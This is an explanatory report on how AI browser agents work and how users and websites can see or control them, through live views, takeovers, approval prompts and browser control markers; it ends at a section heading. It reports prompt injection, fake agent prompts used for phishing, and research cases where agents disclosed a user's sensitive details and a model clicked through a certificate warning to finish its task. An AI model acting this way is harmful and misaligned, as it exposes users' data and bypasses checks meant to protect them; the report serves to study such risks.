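# Showing when an AI is operating a browser: live views, control markers and disclosure to websites

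## What happens when an AI operates a browser, and who might need to know?

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a web browser. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens sites, reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms until it finishes or needs help. Several companies now sell one. OpenAI offers a cloud browser and a Chrome extension with ChatGPT, and Anthropic has an extension called Claude in Chrome. Google has built a feature called auto browse into Chrome itself, and Perplexity, an AI search company, has built its own browser, Comet, around its assistant. These agents often work in the user's own accounts, under their name and with their saved card.

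Most websites are built as if a person is operating the browser, and a site registers a click whether a person or a program made it. The user who delegated the task may not be watching, and anyone who receives a message from the user's account will probably assume the user wrote it. How much the site, the user and the recipient can learn about the AI's role depends on how the agent works and where its browser runs.

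### The agent loop

During a session, which is one continuous run of the browser under its control, a browser agent repeats a short cycle many times. Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models describes four steps. A program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current page. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click, a scroll or some text to type, in a fixed format. The program carries out that action in the browser. It then sends the model a new screenshot and the page's address, and the model proposes the next action.

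In one of Google's examples, the model chooses a click and a program carries it out. The model outputs a position, 450 across and 120 down, with the stated intent "Click the search box to type the destination." Positions run from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the window, so the program has to convert them to pixels. In a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the click lands 648 pixels from the left edge and 108 from the top. The program makes the click using Playwright, a library for automating browsers. A separate safety system may also attach a verdict to the action, in which case the program must ask the user first or drop the action.

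The screenshot, the action and the stated reason therefore exist as data at every step, and whoever builds the product decides whether a person sees them. The browser window is also optional. Google's sample code includes a setting that displays it on the developer's screen, and without that setting the browser runs invisibly.

Some agents do not work from pictures at all. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a measurement study of seven browser agents, distinguishes agents that use annotated screenshots from agents that parse the Document Object Model, the structured tree of text, buttons and fields from which a browser draws the page. Hybrid agents do both. This matters for supervision because a page's structure can contain text that never appears on the screen, so an agent can read things that a person viewing the same page cannot see. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete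 tasks for you with auto browse* warns users about prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a page or an email to redirect the agent, possibly in text hidden from the user.

### Remote browsers and local browsers

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay on the technology behind that lawsuit, divides an agentic browser into a browser engine that communicates with websites, a "harness" that passes instructions to the engine, and a model. The model nearly always runs on its provider's servers. The browser may run there too, or on the user's own machine.

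According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser runs on a separate, remote computer and keeps its own cookies, the small files by which a site recognises a returning visitor. It does not take saved passwords, open tabs or existing sign-ins from the user's devices. When a site requires an account, ChatGPT pauses and the user types the password into a form that sends it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The browser then stays signed in for later tasks until the login expires. A reviewer for MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* signed in to two sites on an iPhone and found those logins also available from a Mac, which suggests that they are stored with OpenAI and not on the phone. Sign-in is a new ability, as an earlier edition of OpenAI's page said that at launch the browser could neither sign in nor pay.

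Requests from a remote browser reach the website from the provider's network, not the user's home. Google publishes the ranges of network addresses that its hosted agents use and the name they put in each request, Google-Agent. The user may see very little on screen. OpenAI tells users to follow progress in the conversation, where ChatGPT also asks for confirmation before a booking or a payment. ChatGPT continues the task after the user closes the computer, and the user can take control through a link when necessary.

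A local agent works in the browser the person already uses. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the extension opens a panel beside the page and uses Chrome's "debugger" permission to click, type and take screenshots. It can act on sites where the person is already signed in, as can OpenAI's Chrome extension. Auto browse needs no extension. 9to5Google (2026) reported that a model in the cloud chooses the actions and the person's device carries them out.

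A local agent shares the person's cookies, so according to Educated Guesswork, "it's basically the user". The agent doesn't need a copy of the password, because when it tells the browser to open a page, the browser sends the cookies as it would for its owner. The requests also come from the owner's network address. In Comet's case, according to the essay, every request comes from the user's browser, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. Many agents also run on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and send the same generic user-agent string, the line of text a browser uses to identify itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that websites can't tell such agents from human visitors by either the address or the string.

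The user of a local agent can see more of its activity but may not be watching. Claude in Chrome shows its panel next to the page and gathers its tabs into a coloured group. But it keeps working when the user switches to another tab, and it can run tasks on a schedule. When the panel runs as a session of Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegated work, it starts in a mode that approves actions automatically and stops only when a safety check requires the user's attention.

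Some products fall between the two arrangements. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a browser inside the company's desktop app. It runs on the user's machine, so websites presumably receive the user's network address, but it starts with no logins. The user can import cookies from an ordinary browser, and every site on the import list is selected by default. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* also describes separate browser data, and directs users to the Chrome extension when a task needs accounts they are already signed in to. An agent on the user's own laptop can therefore start without access to the user's accounts and gain access to most of them in a few clicks.

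(Much of the research tested ChatGPT Atlas, a standalone browser. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent.)

### Three audiences

The supervising user has the most immediate use for information. This is the person who gave the agent its task, whose accounts it uses and whom the provider expects to keep watch. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, and that monitoring is their most important protection. A user who notices a wrong date in time can stop the agent, take over the mouse or refuse a confirmation. A user who notices it afterwards depends on the seller to give a refund. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which covers 30 agent systems as of the end of 2025,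 found that browser agents run with limited intervention once a task is under way, so users may have few chances to step in.

A website operator, the company or person that runs the site, could use the knowledge to let agents in, slow them down, turn them away or demand an extra check before charging a card. It could also count them separately from human visitors, or bill them. Wang and colleagues list access control, traffic statistics and emerging pay-per-visit schemes among the reasons to distinguish agents from people, along with abuses such as ticket scalping and the mass testing of stolen passwords. In the complaint that Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon says it needs agents to identify themselves so it can make sure they pose no risk to its customers.

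The same knowledge lets a site operator act against what its customers want. Educated Guesswork observes that an agent can skip sponsored listings and rank products by the buyer's preferences. This gives a shop that earns money from those listings a reason to keep agents out. OpenAI warns its users that a site may block the cloud browser even though it works normally in their own. An agent that identifies itself may therefore get worse service than one that doesn't, which is the source of much of the disagreement about disclosure.

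The remaining group is the people the agent deals with through the site, such as sellers on a marketplace, staff in a support chat and readers of a forum. They usually cannot see the site's technical records and may currently have no way to tell that software is writing. If they knew, a support worker could ask the account holder to confirm a change to a booking, and a forum reader could give a product recommendation less weight. In IBM's *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband*, the writer let Comet send an email and found that her husband could not tell from the message that she had not written it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all seven agents managed to read a forum thread and compose a long reply.

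Some products require a person's approval before the AI completes certain actions. 9to5Google noted that auto browse leaves the user to press the button that publishes a social media post. This helps protect the user from posting something by accident, but it doesn't tell readers who drafted the post.

### Observability, labelling and identification

"Transparency" covers several things that a product can supply separately. Observability means being able to see the agent's actions, such as which pages it opened, what it typed and which button it pressed. Labelling means being told that software is performing those actions, and identification means being told whose software it is.

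A website operator can often observe a visit in detail without any label showing that an AI is operating the browser. The site's server records each page request, and scripts on the page can record typing, scrolling and mouse movement in detail, as they did on Wang and colleagues' test site. By contrast, a supervising user who is reading the news while auto browse works in another tab can see from that tab's icon that software is at work there, but can't see the steps it takes.

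A website can identify an agent's provider without learning who is using the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests and names chatgpt.com as their source. A site that checks the signature can be confident that the request came from OpenAI's system, but has to rely on the account login to tell which customer gave the order. A site operator who checks only the user-agent string may also miss that the visitor is an agent. When Simon Willison, a software developer, examined a visit by an earlier ChatGPT agent in August 2025, the user-agent string named Chrome, and only the separate signature fields pointed to ChatGPT.

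### Buying aquarium tickets

Suppose a parent has an account with a city aquarium that includes a membership discount and a saved card. The parent asks an agent for two adult and two child tickets for ten o'clock on Saturday, with no extras. The agent has to pick the date and entry time, apply the member's price, untick a donation box and get to the payment page. Along the way, it opens the site's support chat to ask whether pushchairs are allowed.

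If the parent uses ChatGPT's cloud browser with its default settings, ChatGPT asks for permission before it first visits the aquarium's site. It then shows a sign-in form with the site's address and a preview. After that, the parent can follow progress in the conversation or go out. ChatGPT should ask for approval before it pays. ChatGPT signs the requests it sends to the aquarium's site. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that filter traffic for websites, check such signatures automatically, so an aquarium that uses either of them can find out that ChatGPT is shopping in this member's account. If the aquarium doesn't check signatures, it has little evidence beyond a login from an unfamiliar network.

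With auto browse in the parent's own Chrome, the parent reviews a plan and clicks to start. A tab opens with an icon and a glowing edge, and a panel lists the steps. Gemini fills the basket and hands over to the parent, who presses the buy button. The aquarium's records show one visit from the member's usual address with the usual cookies, though software made most of the clicks and a person made the last one. Google's published description of Google-Agent covers agents that run on Google's infrastructure, but auto browse acts on the user's device, so the aquarium cannot count on seeing that name. Claude in Chrome would leave the aquarium in much the same position. Anthropic lists a permission that lets the extension identify itself to Anthropic's servers, but none with the stated purpose of identifying it to the sites it visits.

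The two arrangements thus tend to inform different people. The aquarium can learn a good deal from the cloud browser while the parent is out of the room. The local agent works in front of the parent but gives the aquarium almost no information.

Neither is much help to the support worker who answers the question about pushchairs. The chat window shows the member's name and a polite message. Even the cloud browser's signature reaches only the aquarium's servers or the company that filters its traffic, unless the aquarium has built a way to pass it on to the support worker.

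## How does a live view let a person watch and take over?

When an agent's browser runs on a remote computer, the user can't see it directly, so the provider offers a live view, in which software captures the page as it changes and streams it to a panel in the product or to a web link. If the live view is interactive, the software also sends the viewer's clicks and keystrokes back to the remote browser, which handles them much like input from its own mouse and keyboard. A local agent needs no stream because the page is already on the user's screen, but the user still needs a way to take control.

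### How the picture reaches the viewer

The simplest live views only send images. Upstash, a company that rents cloud computers to developers, can produce a link for each browser tab that shows the tab in real time. A developer can embed that view in a product so that customers can watch the agent work, but they can't click or type in it. For an interactive version, Upstash suggests the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface that lets other programs inspect and control Chrome. The developer's program uses it to stream frames from the browser and send the viewer's input back.

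Cloudflare also rents out remote Chrome browsers, under the name Browser Run. In April 2026, Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* announced live viewing, human intervention and recording for these browsers. According to Cloudflare's *Live View*, the viewer opens a link and sees one of three layouts: a single page, the whole browser with its open tabs, or a single page with developer tools that show its underlying structure. If the agent opens a second tab, someone watching the single-page layout would not see what it does there.

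A developer can make a Cloudflare link read-only. Cloudflare then blocks typing and navigation through that link and puts "READ ONLY" in the tab's title. The agent's program can still operate the browser, and so can a person with an ordinary link.

Skyvern, which sells browser automation, shows the live browser on the same screen as the rest of the task. The stream closes when the task ends, and the user can then open a recording, screenshots and a history of the agent's actions. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, puts an interactive live view beside a written list of steps. The user can click an icon next to a step to see the matching screenshot (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

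Consumer products vary in how much they show. ChatGPT's cloud browser mostly reports in the conversation, though the user can inspect the live website before signing in. According to OpenAI, the desktop app's built-in browser lets the user follow the page and annotate it. Users who want to watch are therefore better off with the desktop browser, though the cloud browser suits tasks they want to leave running.

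### A takeover, step by step

The agent has to pause before a person can safely take the mouse. In Skyvern, the user clicks "Take Control" and the agent stops. The user might do this to correct a form field or because the agent has reached a CAPTCHA, a puzzle sites use to block bots. In Chrome, according to Google, the user goes to the tab where Gemini is working and clicks "Take over task". ChatGPT asks the user to take over when it gets stuck, and the user can also request a link at any time.

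Cloudflare leaves developers to build the pause themselves. In Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, the agent's program creates a live view link and sends it to a person, perhaps by email or Slack. It then issues a "handoff" command with instructions, such as a request to log in to GitHub, and waits for a signal that the person has finished. At the April launch, a person could open the live view and step in, but there was no such signal, so the program had to keep checking the page to work out whether they were done. Cloudflare later added the handoff command to remove the need for this checking.

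The person often has limited time. Skyvern's task timer keeps running while the user has control. Browser Use, an open-source company whose agent runs locally or in its cloud, closes a session after 15 minutes of inactivity, or after four hours even if it is still active, according to Browser Use's *Human in the loop*. Cloudflare lets developers set a limit of up to 30 minutes on a handoff, and there is no limit if they don't set one. But its links have a separate deadline for connecting, which is five minutes by default. In one of Cloudflare's own examples, the program waits ten minutes for a person but the link stops accepting connections after five, so if nobody has connected by then, the program keeps waiting even though nobody can get in.

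Takeovers can also fail. The MacStories reviewer found that ChatGPT's cloud browser sometimes prompted the user for manual help when the interface was frozen or the login panel had not appeared. But on an iPhone, the reviewer was able to take over and get past a CAPTCHA after several challenges.

People often take over to type something private, so it matters whether the agent can see it. With OpenAI's earlier agent, users took over the browser to log in, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* stated that the system captured no screenshots while they were in control. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product. The sign-in form in the cloud browser that replaced it keeps passwords from the model, but OpenAI's help page gives no equivalent assurance about a takeover. A user who takes over to type a card number at a checkout can't tell from the page whether the model receives a picture of it. OpenAI also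 tells users never to paste payment details into the conversation.

Google handles passwords much as OpenAI's form does. Google says its Password Manager can, with the user's permission, fill in a login without sharing the password with Gemini.

Cloudflare recommends handoffs for credentials that a developer doesn't want to pass to the agent's program, but the program can stay connected to the page throughout. In Cloudflare's example without the handoff command, the program repeatedly checks the page for a username while the person logs in. A careless or malicious program could presumably read other things on the page in the same way. If private information, such as a card number in a form, is still visible when the user returns control, an agent that works from screenshots will receive it in the next one.

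To return control, the user clicks "Release Control" in Skyvern, or "Resume" or "Give back task" in Chrome. In Cloudflare's version, the person chooses "Done" or "Failed", and the program receives the answer, with a reason if the handoff failed.

When the person hands back control, the agent has to work out what changed. Skyvern's agent continues from the current state of the page, so it sees the result of the takeover but not necessarily the steps that led there. Cloudflare's signal indicates whether the person succeeded, but not what they did. Suppose the parent buying aquarium tickets takes over and switches from Saturday to Sunday because ten o'clock on Saturday has sold out. When the agent resumes, it finds Sunday tickets in the basket and an instruction that asks for Saturday. It could easily treat the change as a mistake and reverse it, so the parent should tell it about the new date.

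Resuming can also go wrong for technical reasons. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent would try to continue from where it left off, but might have to restart the run or ask the user to take over again.

### Approval prompts and watch mode

A live view only helps while someone is looking at it, so providers also make agents stop before certain actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of the company's first browser agent on 100 tasks of the kind OpenAI expected from users. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

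OpenAI then trained the model to request confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On a test set of 607 tasks, the model did so in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. These are the company's own figures for a model from January 2025. The 92% measures only whether the model requested confirmation, not whether a person would notice a mistake, such as the wrong date on tickets, before approving the purchase.

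Current products ask for approval in different ways. ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat. Gemini in Chrome is meant to ask before it sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a web form or schedules an event. For a few steps, including the final step of a payment and accepting terms of service, it may ask the user to take over completely. Taking over a payment gives the user a better chance of noticing a mistake, because they press the button on the shop's own page, which shows the price and date. With a confirmation in chat, the user depends on how well the agent describes the action. In an earlier edition of its instructions, OpenAI told users to check the website, recipient, item, date and price before approving anything.

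Users can also weaken these checks to save time. On some websites, Claude in Chrome needs approval for every action, but the user can choose to allow all future actions on that site instead of approving them one at a time. Anthropic calls single approvals the safest option. ChatGPT's cloud browser has a separate setting for which sites it may open. The user can review every new site, have ChatGPT stop only when an address seems unsafe, or allow all sites, which OpenAI advises against. Even with the loosest setting, ChatGPT is supposed to ask before making a payment.

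Operator's watch mode required the user to be present on sensitive sites, such as email services. Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task when they came back. ChatGPT agent also had a watch mode, and the Atlas browser paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

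OpenAI doesn't mention a watch mode in its instructions for the current cloud browser, and a strict one would conflict with the product's main attraction, its ability to work unattended. OpenAI now seems to rely on asking the user at particular moments instead of keeping them at the screen. That may not be a great loss, because watch mode could detect when someone left the page but not when they stopped paying attention.

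### What a live view leaves out

A live view shows that an agent clicked a button but not why. Skyvern adds a timeline that pairs screenshots with the agent's stated reasons, which the user can read after the task ends. Magentic-UI displays similar text during the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that these explanations may not reflect the process that produced the action. Participants in their own study missed errors even though they had access to the steps, the screenshots and the live view.

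A live view may also leave out information the agent used. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, gave ChatGPT agent a page that hid a shoe's price until the visitor dealt with a permission request. The agent found the price in the page's source code, so a viewer would have seen a page with no price, followed by a correct answer. Cloudflare's developer tools layout would let a technically skilled viewer inspect that code, but few shoppers would think to do so.

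A live view does not show where the data goes. A cloud model needs a description of each page, so the contents of an inbox may leave the user's computer without any visible change on the screen. Browser settings are also hard to see. Ukani and colleagues found that Browser Use and Amazon's Nova Act agent switched off encryption for passwords saved in Chromium on Linux. Browser Use later removed that setting, and Amazon added a warning to its documentation.

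People watching a live view may be more likely to miss an action because they got bored and left than because it happened too quickly. Many agents are slow because they wait for the model between steps, and participants who used Magentic-UI complained about the delay and wanted to do other things while it ran. But viewers can also miss fast actions, since a program can fill in a whole form faster than a person can read it. Magentic-UI takes its screenshots at regular intervals, so a brief event may not appear in any of them.

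### Could a viewer have seen the privacy problems?

Ukani and colleagues tested eight browser agents in the autumn of 2025. They applied 15 measurements to each one and found 30 privacy vulnerabilities, with between two and seven per agent. They counted a problem only if a person using the underlying browser directly would not have faced it. (For agents built on Chromium, they compared the results with ordinary Chrome.)

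The total of 30 vulnerabilities is less alarming than it sounds, because a flaw that affects six agents counts six times, and seven of the 30 are only that an agent requires a model on someone else's servers. The list is still useful for testing what a live view can reveal, because the researchers recorded both what each agent did and what its browser displayed.

Many of the tests used a small online shoe shop, where the agent's task was to find the lowest price. The first page linked to two products on other domains. One product's page was ordinary, and the other's had something extra, such as a cookie banner or a form asking for an email address. The user had never mentioned either domain, so the agent had no reason to think the user trusted them.

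A viewer could in principle have seen ten of the 30 problems happen, six of which involved personal information. The researchers invented a user called Sarah and gave the agents her details in advance, for example in an earlier conversation. Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic tool that controls a whole desktop, and Director, a cloud agent from Browserbase, then gave the shop her email address, login details, age, race and sexual orientation. Director also disclosed her credit card number. A viewer would probably have been startled to see an agent enter someone's sexual orientation in a form about shoes, but to prevent the disclosure they would have had to stop the agent before it submitted the form.

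The other four visible problems involved cookie banners. Four agents accepted all cookies on at least one test page, even though the button to refuse them was just as easy to press. In most of these cases, the viewer could have seen the click, but when Browser Use ran on Chromium, a preinstalled extension accepted the cookies automatically, so there may have been no click to see. Project Mariner, a research prototype from Google, asked the user what to do.

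Eight more problems were missing warnings. Chrome normally warns people before they open a site on Google's list of phishing and malware pages. Six of the agents showed no such warning on a harmless test page from that list, and two didn't warn about a site whose security certificate had been revoked. The viewer would have seen what looked like an ordinary page, and would have noticed the problem only if they knew to expect a warning.

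Ukani and colleagues describe how this could expose someone's bank password. An agent sorting the user's email follows a link to a fake bank site and asks the user to log in. The user assumes the agent has checked the site and types the password. A live view offers little protection because it would show a convincing copy of the bank's page. Takeover might increase the risk, since the agent's request gives the user a reason to type the password. Perplexity fixed the missing warnings in Comet after the researchers reported them. OpenAI dismissed the report about ChatGPT agent, but in its current cloud browser a second model checks sign-in pages for signs of phishing before the form appears.

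In one test, Browser Use displayed a warning about an untrusted certificate, and the Claude model operating it clicked through the warning to finish the task. Someone watching at that moment could have stopped the model.

The remaining 12 problems would have been hard or impossible to see in the live view. They include seven agents' dependence on remote models. Director was running a version of Chromium that was 16 major releases out of date, which left it open to known attacks until the company updated it. It also kept data from one session to the next without telling users or letting them delete it. Nova Act and Browser Use separated stored data less strictly than Chrome does, which makes it easier for advertisers to follow a person from site to site. Browser Use also gave websites permission to send notifications without asking.

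Several of these products have changed or disappeared since the tests, so the counts are out of date as a guide to choosing an agent. Users still can't detect an outdated browser or a missing phishing warning by watching the page more carefully, so they have to rely on the provider or on researchers who run tests like these.

### Who else can watch, and what they can replay

A live view of a logged-in session can expose everything the agent opens, so the link to it needs protection. Many services put an access token, a long string that works like a password, in the link so that viewers don't need an account. Anyone who obtains an Upstash link, for example, can watch the tab. The risk is greater when the view is interactive. Browser Use tells developers to treat its links as credentials because anyone who has one can interact with the browser. If a developer posts such a link in a Slack channel,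 every member may be able to operate the user's account.

Services limit this risk in different ways. Upstash revokes its links when the cloud computer pauses, and the developer has to request new ones after it resumes. A link from Hyperbrowser's *Live View* works while the session is active, for up to 12 hours. CloudCruise, another automation company, issues a single-use token, which should make a forwarded link useless once someone has opened it. Developers using Cloudflare can set the deadline for opening a link anywhere from one minute to an hour, but the deadline doesn't necessarily remove someone who is already watching. Cloudflare also lists all active sessions in the customer's dashboard, where a colleague with access could open one without a link.

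A recording can expose sensitive information even after the session ends. Skyvern automatically records a video of every task. This helps users find out later where the agent went wrong, but the video may also include whatever appeared on screen during a takeover. Cloudflare records only when the developer asks for it, and it stores changes to the page's structure instead of video. Cloudflare says its recordings also include user interactions and page navigation, so a developer should check what is recorded before asking someone to type a password.

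ChatGPT agent's screenshots stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then took up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of staff and contractors could view them, for instance to investigate abuse or, unless the user had opted out, to improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI applies the user's general ChatGPT data settings to information from the websites the cloud browser visits.

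The agent's access can also outlast the live view and the task, because the cloud browser stays signed in. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the saved cookie is enough to get into the account without the password or a second security code. Closing the conversation doesn't remove the cookie. To sign the agent out, the user has to open the cloud browser's settings in ChatGPT and clear the data for that site.

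## How do browsers show that software is in control?

Someone with an agent working in their own browser needs to see at a glance which tabs it is using. Browsers show this with control markers, which are visible signs that software rather than the person is operating a window or tab. Browser makers designed the first markers for software testing, long before AI agents, and Chrome now shows one of them when an AI coding agent connects to it.

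### Markers built for software tests

Web developers test their sites with scripts that open a browser, click through pages and check the results. The WebDriver standard, which defines commands for such scripts, recommends that browsers make automated windows look different from ordinary ones, for example with a colourful decoration around the window.

Safari goes furthest in separating automated windows from ordinary ones. According to Apple's *About WebDriver for Safari*, tests run only in special windows with an orange address field. These windows start without the user's browsing history, saved form data or settings, so a test can't read private information and one test can't affect the next.

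A stray click by the developer during a test could change the result, so Safari covers the window with an invisible "glass pane" that intercepts mouse clicks, typing and attempts to resize the window. Anyone who tries to use the window sees a dialog offering to continue the session, stop it or turn off all automation. If they stop the session, the script permanently loses its connection, but the window stays open so they can inspect the page.

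Firefox marks its normal windows instead. Since 2017 it has shown a striped orange address bar and a small robot icon when another program can control it through Marionette, Firefox's automation component. Mozilla's *Show UX cue when Firefox is under control by Marionette* records the discussion behind the design. One participant asked why anyone would need the sign, since people who automate a browser presumably know they are doing it. Andreas Tolfsen, the developer who wrote the change, replied that he had himself mistaken an automated window for his own. He wanted to make it less likely that people would type private information into the wrong window. (Firefox has a separate flag, navigator.webdriver, that tells the page about the automation, whereas Mozilla intends the orange bar as a warning to the user.)

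The first draft only coloured the address bar. Tolfsen added the robot after a colleague doubted that colour alone would be enough.

Chrome shows a bar below the toolbar that reads "Chrome is being controlled by automated test software." The bar replaced a warning about extensions. That warning could disrupt tests because it interfered with keyboard focus, which determines where typed text goes. A comment in Chromium's *Add an infobar if a session is being controlled* describes the new bar as "even scarier" than the old warning. The first version had no buttons and stayed in place when the browser moved to another page. It appeared only if Chrome had been started with a particular switch, which Chrome's own WebDriver program turned on automatically.

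Chrome has a second notice for extensions that use the debugger permission, which Claude in Chrome relies on. UiPath's *Debugging banner notification after extension upgrade to Manifest V3* (2024) describes one example, a bar with a Cancel button and a message that "UiPath Studio Web Automation" has started debugging the browser. This notice addresses a different problem from the first, because an extension can start debugging while the person is using the browser for something else and may not expect any automation.

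Some Chrome extensions have a background page, which runs out of sight and has no tab. When Vladislav Kaznacheev made it possible for one extension to debug another's background page, he limited this to browsers started with a special switch, because Chrome had no way to notify the user visually. Google's current developer reference, *chrome.debugger*, still lists such a restriction.

### Markers on AI agents

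Some AI agents now trigger these older notices. Google's Chrome DevTools MCP lets an AI coding agent connect to the browser a developer is already using, once the developer has turned on remote debugging in Chrome. Chrome then asks for permission each time the tool requests a session and displays the "automated test software" bar while the session is active, according to Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP*.

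Chromium's remote debugging bar reuses the text written for test scripts (Chromium, 2025), which is a poor fit for an AI agent working in someone's everyday browser. The bar adds a button that opens the page for managing remote debugging, so a user who wants to stop the agent may first need to find the right setting there.

When Claude in Chrome takes control of a page, Chrome should show its debugging notice in addition to the extension's own coloured tab group.

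Gemini's auto browse has markers designed for an agent. According to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026), the tab Gemini opens has a badge with a cursor and a sparkle, and a glow surrounds it. An indicator in the top-right corner of the Chrome window also shows that auto browse is active, and it stays in view when the user switches to another tab.

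ChatGPT's cloud browser has no window on the user's screen where a control marker could appear, so a user reading another site would see no sign of the agent.

| Marker | Form | When it appears | Visible from other tabs? | How to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari automation window | Orange address field and invisible pane over the window | During automated tests | Only within the automation window | Dialog that appears when the user tries to interact |
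| Firefox remote control | Striped orange address bar and robot icon | While another program can take control | Yes | Close Firefox |
| Chrome test notice | Bar at the top | After a launch for automation, or during remote debugging | Yes, in every window | Button to the settings page, for remote debugging |
| Chrome debugging notice | Bar at the top that names the extension | While an extension is attached to any tab, and for five seconds afterwards | Yes, in every window | Cancel |
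| Gemini auto browse | Tab badge, glow and a sign in the corner of the window | During a task | The badge and corner sign are | Stop in the panel, "Take over task", or close the tab |

### What a user needs to know

A marker first needs to show the user which tab the agent is using. Suppose the parent buying aquarium tickets has two tabs open on the aquarium's site, one for the agent and one for checking the opening hours. If the agent is an extension that relies on Chrome's debugging notice, both tabs show the same bar, because Chrome displays this type of notice in every tab of every window until someone dismisses it or the program closes it (Chromium, 2014). The parent learns that an agent is active somewhere but could easily change the date in the wrong tab. Gemini's badge and Claude's tab group both solve this problem.

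The user also needs to know who has control at the moment. Firefox's robot icon doesn't show this, because it appears whenever Firefox can accept outside commands. In Mozilla's *Disable automation cue UI for mozscreenshots*, one developer asked why Firefox displayed the icon when no program was using the connection. Another replied that remote control stays on until Firefox closes, even if the program disconnects. The icon is a reasonable warning about possible access, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether it is safe to start typing.

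A marker that disappears too early is worse, because the user may think the agent has finished. Chrome's debugging notice used to have this fault. If an extension was attached to two tabs and detached from one, the notice closed five seconds later even though the extension still had access to the other. Chromium's *Don't close infobar on first chrome.debugger.detach* fixed this by keeping the notice open until the extension has detached from every tab.

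Agents also need to show when they are waiting for the person. Older markers don't show this because test scripts rarely need a person's input. An agent may stop at a login page or a payment, and a parent buying ten o'clock tickets could lose them if they don't realise it is waiting. Google shows a notification at the top of the browser and a "Check your task" button that the user can click to respond.

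Finally, the user needs an obvious stop control and needs to know what it will do. Chrome's debugging notice can be confusing because the effect of clicking Cancel depends on the extension. UiPath tells its users that they can safely close the bar with Cancel. HttpWatch is an extension that records network traffic, and its *Recording is Stopped by Clicking on Debugging Banner* warns that recording stops immediately if the user clicks Cancel or closes the bar. Someone who closes the bar to make room on the screen could therefore interrupt an agent halfway through a form. Safari's dialog handles this better because it asks whether to stop before anything happens.

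When a debugging connection ends, Chrome gives the extension a reason that distinguishes a user's cancellation from a closed tab. An agent could use this to recognize that the person wanted it to stop, and avoid trying to reconnect.

Chrome also shows an icon in its history next to the sites Gemini visited, so the parent can check that evening which pages they opened themselves and which the agent opened.

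### Could a website fake the marker?

In a browser window, the website controls the page area and can draw almost anything there. The browser controls the frame around it, which includes the toolbar, address bar and tabs. A marker in the page area is easy to imitate, because a site can draw its own glowing border, moving cursor or "Take over task" button.

A malicious ticket shop could steal a password by displaying a box that looks like a message from the agent and asks the user to sign in to their email before the purchase can continue. Genuine requests come with a notification in the browser's frame, but the user would have to know this and remember to check for it.

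A page might also show a fake marker so that the user thinks an agent is busy and leaves the tab alone, or it might hide a real marker. Extensions that draw a border or cursor inside the page are at risk because the site's own code may be able to hide or copy what they add. Chrome's notices are safer because Chrome draws them outside the page.

Websites can sometimes fake signs in the browser's frame too. They choose the title and small icon on their own tabs, so a site could pick an icon that resembles Gemini's badge. The sign in the corner of the window would be much harder to copy. A page in full-screen mode can draw an entire fake browser, including the address bar. In a live view of a remote browser, even the real frame is only part of a picture inside a web page, so its position doesn't prove that it is genuine.

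A program that controls the browser is harder to guard against than a dishonest website. When Tolfsen proposed the Firefox marker, a reviewer pointed out that software with access to Marionette could run code with full control over Firefox's interface and remove the orange bar. Tolfsen conceded this, but argued that an attacker able to start Marionette already had access to the user's computer, which was a much bigger problem, and that the marker still added an obstacle.

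The reviewer was unconvinced and asked why Firefox needed the marker if abuse wasn't the concern. If it was, he said, Firefox should draw the marker at a deeper level, perhaps in the title bar, where the controlling program couldn't easily change it. Tolfsen replied that some desktop systems have no title bars. He had considered a coloured border around the window, but this would change the window's dimensions, which many people running tests need to keep the same. They settled on the simpler design.

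The marker soon proved easy to remove. A Mozilla testing tool that takes regular screenshots of Firefox needed them without the orange bar, so Tolfsen suggested a few lines of code to remove it. He refused to add a setting to hide the bar because he didn't want to make it trivial for an attacker to disguise an automated browser. When another developer challenged that reasoning, he said Mozilla wasn't presenting the marker as a security feature.

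The Firefox marker therefore protects well against honest mix-ups but only weakly against malicious programs. Chrome's debugging notice is somewhat stronger because Chrome draws it, not the extension. Even so, HttpWatch tells users how to hide it permanently by starting Chrome with an extra switch. Someone who finds the bar annoying while recording network traffic might hide it this way, then install an AI agent months later and never see a notice.

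None of these markers would reveal a prompt injection. If an injected prompt sends Gemini to a different shop, the badge and glow look the same because Gemini is still in control.

### Do people notice indicators?

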